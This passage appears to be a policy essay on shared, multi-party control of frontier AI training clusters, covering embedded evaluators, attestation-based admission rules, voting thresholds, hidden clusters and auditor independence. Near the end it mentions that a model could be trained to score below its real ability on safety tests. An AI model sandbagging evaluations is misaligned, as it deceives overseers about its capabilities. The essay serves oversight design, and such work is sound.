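Anthropic and OpenAI have also started to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let them see model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. The blogger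 thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

These commitments cover access and publication, and give outsiders no vote on which servers or programs join a cluster. Even the terms of access and publication are in dispute. As recently as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI has since said it does not seek the right to approve whole reports, and Anthropic has said it reserves that right only for evaluators it has not worked with before. An evaluator can report a problem, but the run continues unless the company stops it.

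Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). That power would cover models but not the servers that train them.

Shared control over a training cluster would combine parts at very different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and it rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as "speculative".

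| Part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Votes on the code and nodes of a replicated service | In use, although Microsoft is retiring the product that gave customers the votes |
| Votes on individual processors | In use at the Secret Network |
| Keys released only to approved code | In use in the large clouds |
| Threshold approval of members across different vendors' hardware | Prototype by Xu and colleagues |
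| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | First agreements in place, without votes |
| Several signatures before a training run starts | Proposal; Ansari found no prototype |
| Chips that stop without a licence from several governments | Proposal; needs new hardware |

Ansari also writes that GPU enclaves don't yet support work spread over several GPUs, but the source for this dates from 2025. Asad and Grunseid have since trained models on one protected server with eight GPUs, which is still far from 2,048 servers.

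### Who could vote

Five parties are plausible voters, and each can check something that the others cannot easily see.

| Voter | What it could check | Weakness as a voter |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the program is the one it intended to run | Benefits from a larger and faster run |
| Cloud provider | Processor IDs against its inventory, repairs, who entered the building | May be the operator that the vote should check |
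| Outside auditor | Source code, datasets and test results | Small staff, often paid by the developer |
| Government agency | Chip sales records and, with legal powers, the site itself | May lack specialists or use its vote for unrelated aims |
| Internal security team | Which employee requested a change and whether it followed procedure | Works for the developer |

The security team's role resembles one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states. The draft requires two authorised people for critical operations on protected weights, one of them from the most strictly vetted group of staff, and allows only tested and signed code to run where the weights are. These rules protect a company from a disloyal employee, but they do not protect outsiders from the company.

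The security team therefore shouldn't have a separate vote. With five equal voters, the developer, its security team and its cloud provider would form a majority without any outsider. The example below has four votes, and the developer's vote counts only if both its training team and its security team have signed. If the developer owns the data centre, it is also the operator, and only three independent voters remain.

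### Voting on a rule instead of on servers

At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the 2,048-server job would need about eight replacements a day. Even if the voters approved spares in advance, so that the job never waited for a vote, they would receive about 720 requests in a three-month run, at all hours. They would also have little to judge, because each request only requires comparing a measurement, a firmware version and a processor ID with a list, which software can do more reliably than a tired official.

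The voters can instead approve an admission rule that sets the permitted code, the minimum firmware level (TCB version), the list of processors and the maximum job size. The service then applies the rule to each server. The minimum firmware level changes when a vendor fixes a flaw, and the processor list changes when new machines arrive.

The code may change more often. If every planned interruption in Meta's run had brought a new measured program, the voters would have voted about six times a week. The developer can reduce the number of votes by keeping settings such as the learning rate in a separate file. The voters approve a range for each setting, and the program rejects values outside it.

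The following thresholds are an illustration for four voters.

| Decision | Who must agree | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a failed server | Nobody; the service decides | Approved code and firmware, listed processor, at most 2,048 working servers and 32 spares |
| Change the training code | Three of four, including the auditor | Takes effect at the next membership epoch |
| List a new processor or raise the firmware floor | Two of four, including the auditor or the agency | No increase in size |
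| Enlarge the job | Three of four, including the agency | A new fixed maximum |
| Remove servers in an emergency | Any one voter | Four servers per voter per day; they may return after three days unless a second voter confirms the removal |
| Continue the run | Two of four, including the auditor or the agency | Every 30 days |
| Change these rules or the voting service's own code | All four | None |

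The last row covers the voting service's code because three voters could otherwise approve a version that ignored the other rows.

Emergency removal needs a low threshold because a compromised server may be leaking weights while a vote takes place. The limits keep one hostile voter from stopping the run, since that voter could keep out at most 12 servers at a time. With eight failures a day and two days per repair, another 16 would be out, and the 32 spares would cover all 28. Each removal would waste about 2,500 GPU-hours on a restart, so one a day would waste less than 1% of the job's daily 393,000.

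### When a vote binds the operator

A vote against a server has no effect if the operator can give that server the checkpoint key anyway. This could happen if the cloud provider can edit the key broker's policy or the developer keeps its own copy of the key. The broker has to release keys only to servers on the voters' list, and no single party should be able to change that rule. The voters could also hold shares of the key, so that even a restart from an offline backup requires several voters.

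One party can also control the approvals. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) analyses a rule that requires two of three approvers to agree. If one party can reset the approvers' login credentials, it can supply both approvals. A hardware security module also provides no independent check if it accepts whatever approvals its client presents. In the training job, each voter would have to keep its own signing key, and the broker would have to verify the signed ballots or a receipt from the ledger rather than trust a message from the operator.

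The operator can also try to keep the voters from reaching the service. If all five of the service's nodes are in the operator's data centre, the operator can block an emergency removal by cutting the network. If three of the nodes are elsewhere, the service keeps its majority and can record the removal. The operator can still cut the training servers off from those three nodes, but then the servers' authorisation runs out within about an hour.

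Petrie and colleagues reach the same design for chips. They argue that a licence with an expiry date is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block an order to stop. A licence built into the chip would bind the operator even without enclaves or keys. In the training job, by contrast, the training code checks for a current authorisation, so the auditor has to make sure each new version still includes that check.

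### Training in another cluster

A developer that has the dataset and an early copy of the weights can continue training on machines that no voter has seen. Keeping the weights inside the attested cluster from the first training step makes this harder. The developer could still start training again from scratch with its own data, so the vote can't replace a search for undeclared clusters.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such clusters the hardest part of enforcing an agreement. They cite a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. The catalogue covered only large sites, so a determined search would find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 GPUs, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 5,000 GPUs could repeat Llama 3's 54 days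 of training in about six months, if it were equally efficient.

A developer could also spread one run over several small sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists possible responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though skilled operators might disguise it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes grouping chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it, so that an operator could not easily combine several groups into a large cluster. It also suggests letting developers prove which chips took part in a run, because a developer might otherwise report only some of them.

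The risk of hidden training also affects whether rivals would accept joint control. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. The agreement lasts while the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Growing computing power shortens the time a cheater needs, and in one example the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. A shared member list could lower the cost of monitoring declared clusters, but the figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't cover hidden clusters.

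Some developers may want such limits if their competitors accept them too. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading laboratories signed a July 2026 letter calling for the ability to pace frontier AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

### Vetoes and missing votes

A voter who can block changes can also delay a training run that uses 393,000 GPU-hours a day. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that vetoes held by many parties can give each of them great power and block useful work, including work towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

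The example rule limits this danger because a failed vote doesn't change the job. If the auditor rejects a new version, training continues on the old one, and the service still replaces broken servers. The refusal would seriously disrupt training only if the old version no longer worked, for example because a bug stopped every restart. To prepare for that, the voters could keep the previous version on the approved list and name a second auditor whose signature counts equally.

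The auditor and the agency can together stop the whole run by withholding their votes for the 30-day renewal, but neither can do so alone.

Ansari lists unresponsive signatories as an unsolved problem. Treating silence as consent would be unsafe, because an operator who controlled a voter's connection could block a "no" vote and wait for the deadline. Treating silence as refusal is safer, but one lost key could then prevent any rule change, since all four voters must approve. Each voter would need a backup key, stored where the operator can't reach it.

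### Collusion and skill

The thresholds depend on the voters being independent. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor with a vote would need to follow at least the same rule, and someone other than the developer should choose and pay the auditor.

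Signed ballots on a public ledger might deter collusion, because they would show afterwards who approved a harmful change.

Honest voters may still be unable to judge what they approve. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team. Reviewing a code change is a smaller task because the auditor can compare the new version with one it has already reviewed. The auditor must also build the image from that source and check that its measurement matches the one up for approval. Otherwise, the auditor could approve harmless source code while the servers ran something else.

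Voters without specialists could delegate the review. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for institutions that train models together without pooling their data. Reviewers sign each application, and each site decides which reviewers it trusts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes reviews of training code among 28 ways to check compliance with an agreement, but notes that some are not ready for use.

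Reviewers would need access to code that companies guard closely. Reuters reports that the AI companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An auditor that voted on several developers' clusters would raise the same worry about leaks. The government agency might therefore see only the auditor's signed findings, the size of the run and the list of machines.

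### Dependence on the chip vendors

Every voter relies on the same certificates from NVIDIA and from Intel or AMD. If a vendor's root key leaked, or a government forced the vendor to sign false evidence, a fake server could pass every check in the admission rule.

Because the voters' own service needs no GPUs, they can reduce this dependence for it by running its nodes on hardware from different vendors, as in the prototype by Xu and colleagues. An attacker would then need more than a flaw in one vendor's processors to rewrite the member list.

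The voters need evidence about the training servers that doesn't come from the chips. Inspectors could compare the machines in the racks with the processor list, and Ansari rates such inspections as deployable today. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. The recording could help voters notice weights leaving the data centre, even if every attestation report were false.

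On-site checks are also necessary because chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Thiergart and colleagues add that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's enclave to isolate their memory and verify their code, so an attack on the CPU can undermine both. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. For the training job, that would mean seals on the servers and regular visits by someone the operator doesn't employ.

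### Approved code with an unacceptable purpose

Attestation identifies a program, but the same program can train a medical assistant or a hacking tool, depending on the data. A vote on the code alone would therefore let the developer decide what the run is for.

The voters can approve a fuller description of the run, including hashes of the datasets, a step limit and a schedule of tests. The training program then compares each data file with its approved hash and stops at the step limit. The auditor still has to inspect the data, because a hash does not reveal what the data contains.

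*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might want to verify details of each other's training, such as which tests were run and when, the results, and how much reinforcement learning the model received. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could refuse to continue training if a model exceeded a capability threshold. In the example job, the service could do this without new chips by withholding the next authorisation until the auditor had received and accepted a scheduled test result. A bad result would then stop the run, whereas an embedded evaluator today can only report it.

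The tests are the weak point. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to score below its real ability, and that "safe" may be too vague a property for a device to check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test setting. The voters would have to decide whether the run was acceptable based on the data, the stated purpose and imperfect tests. Attestation could then hold the job to the terms they had approved.
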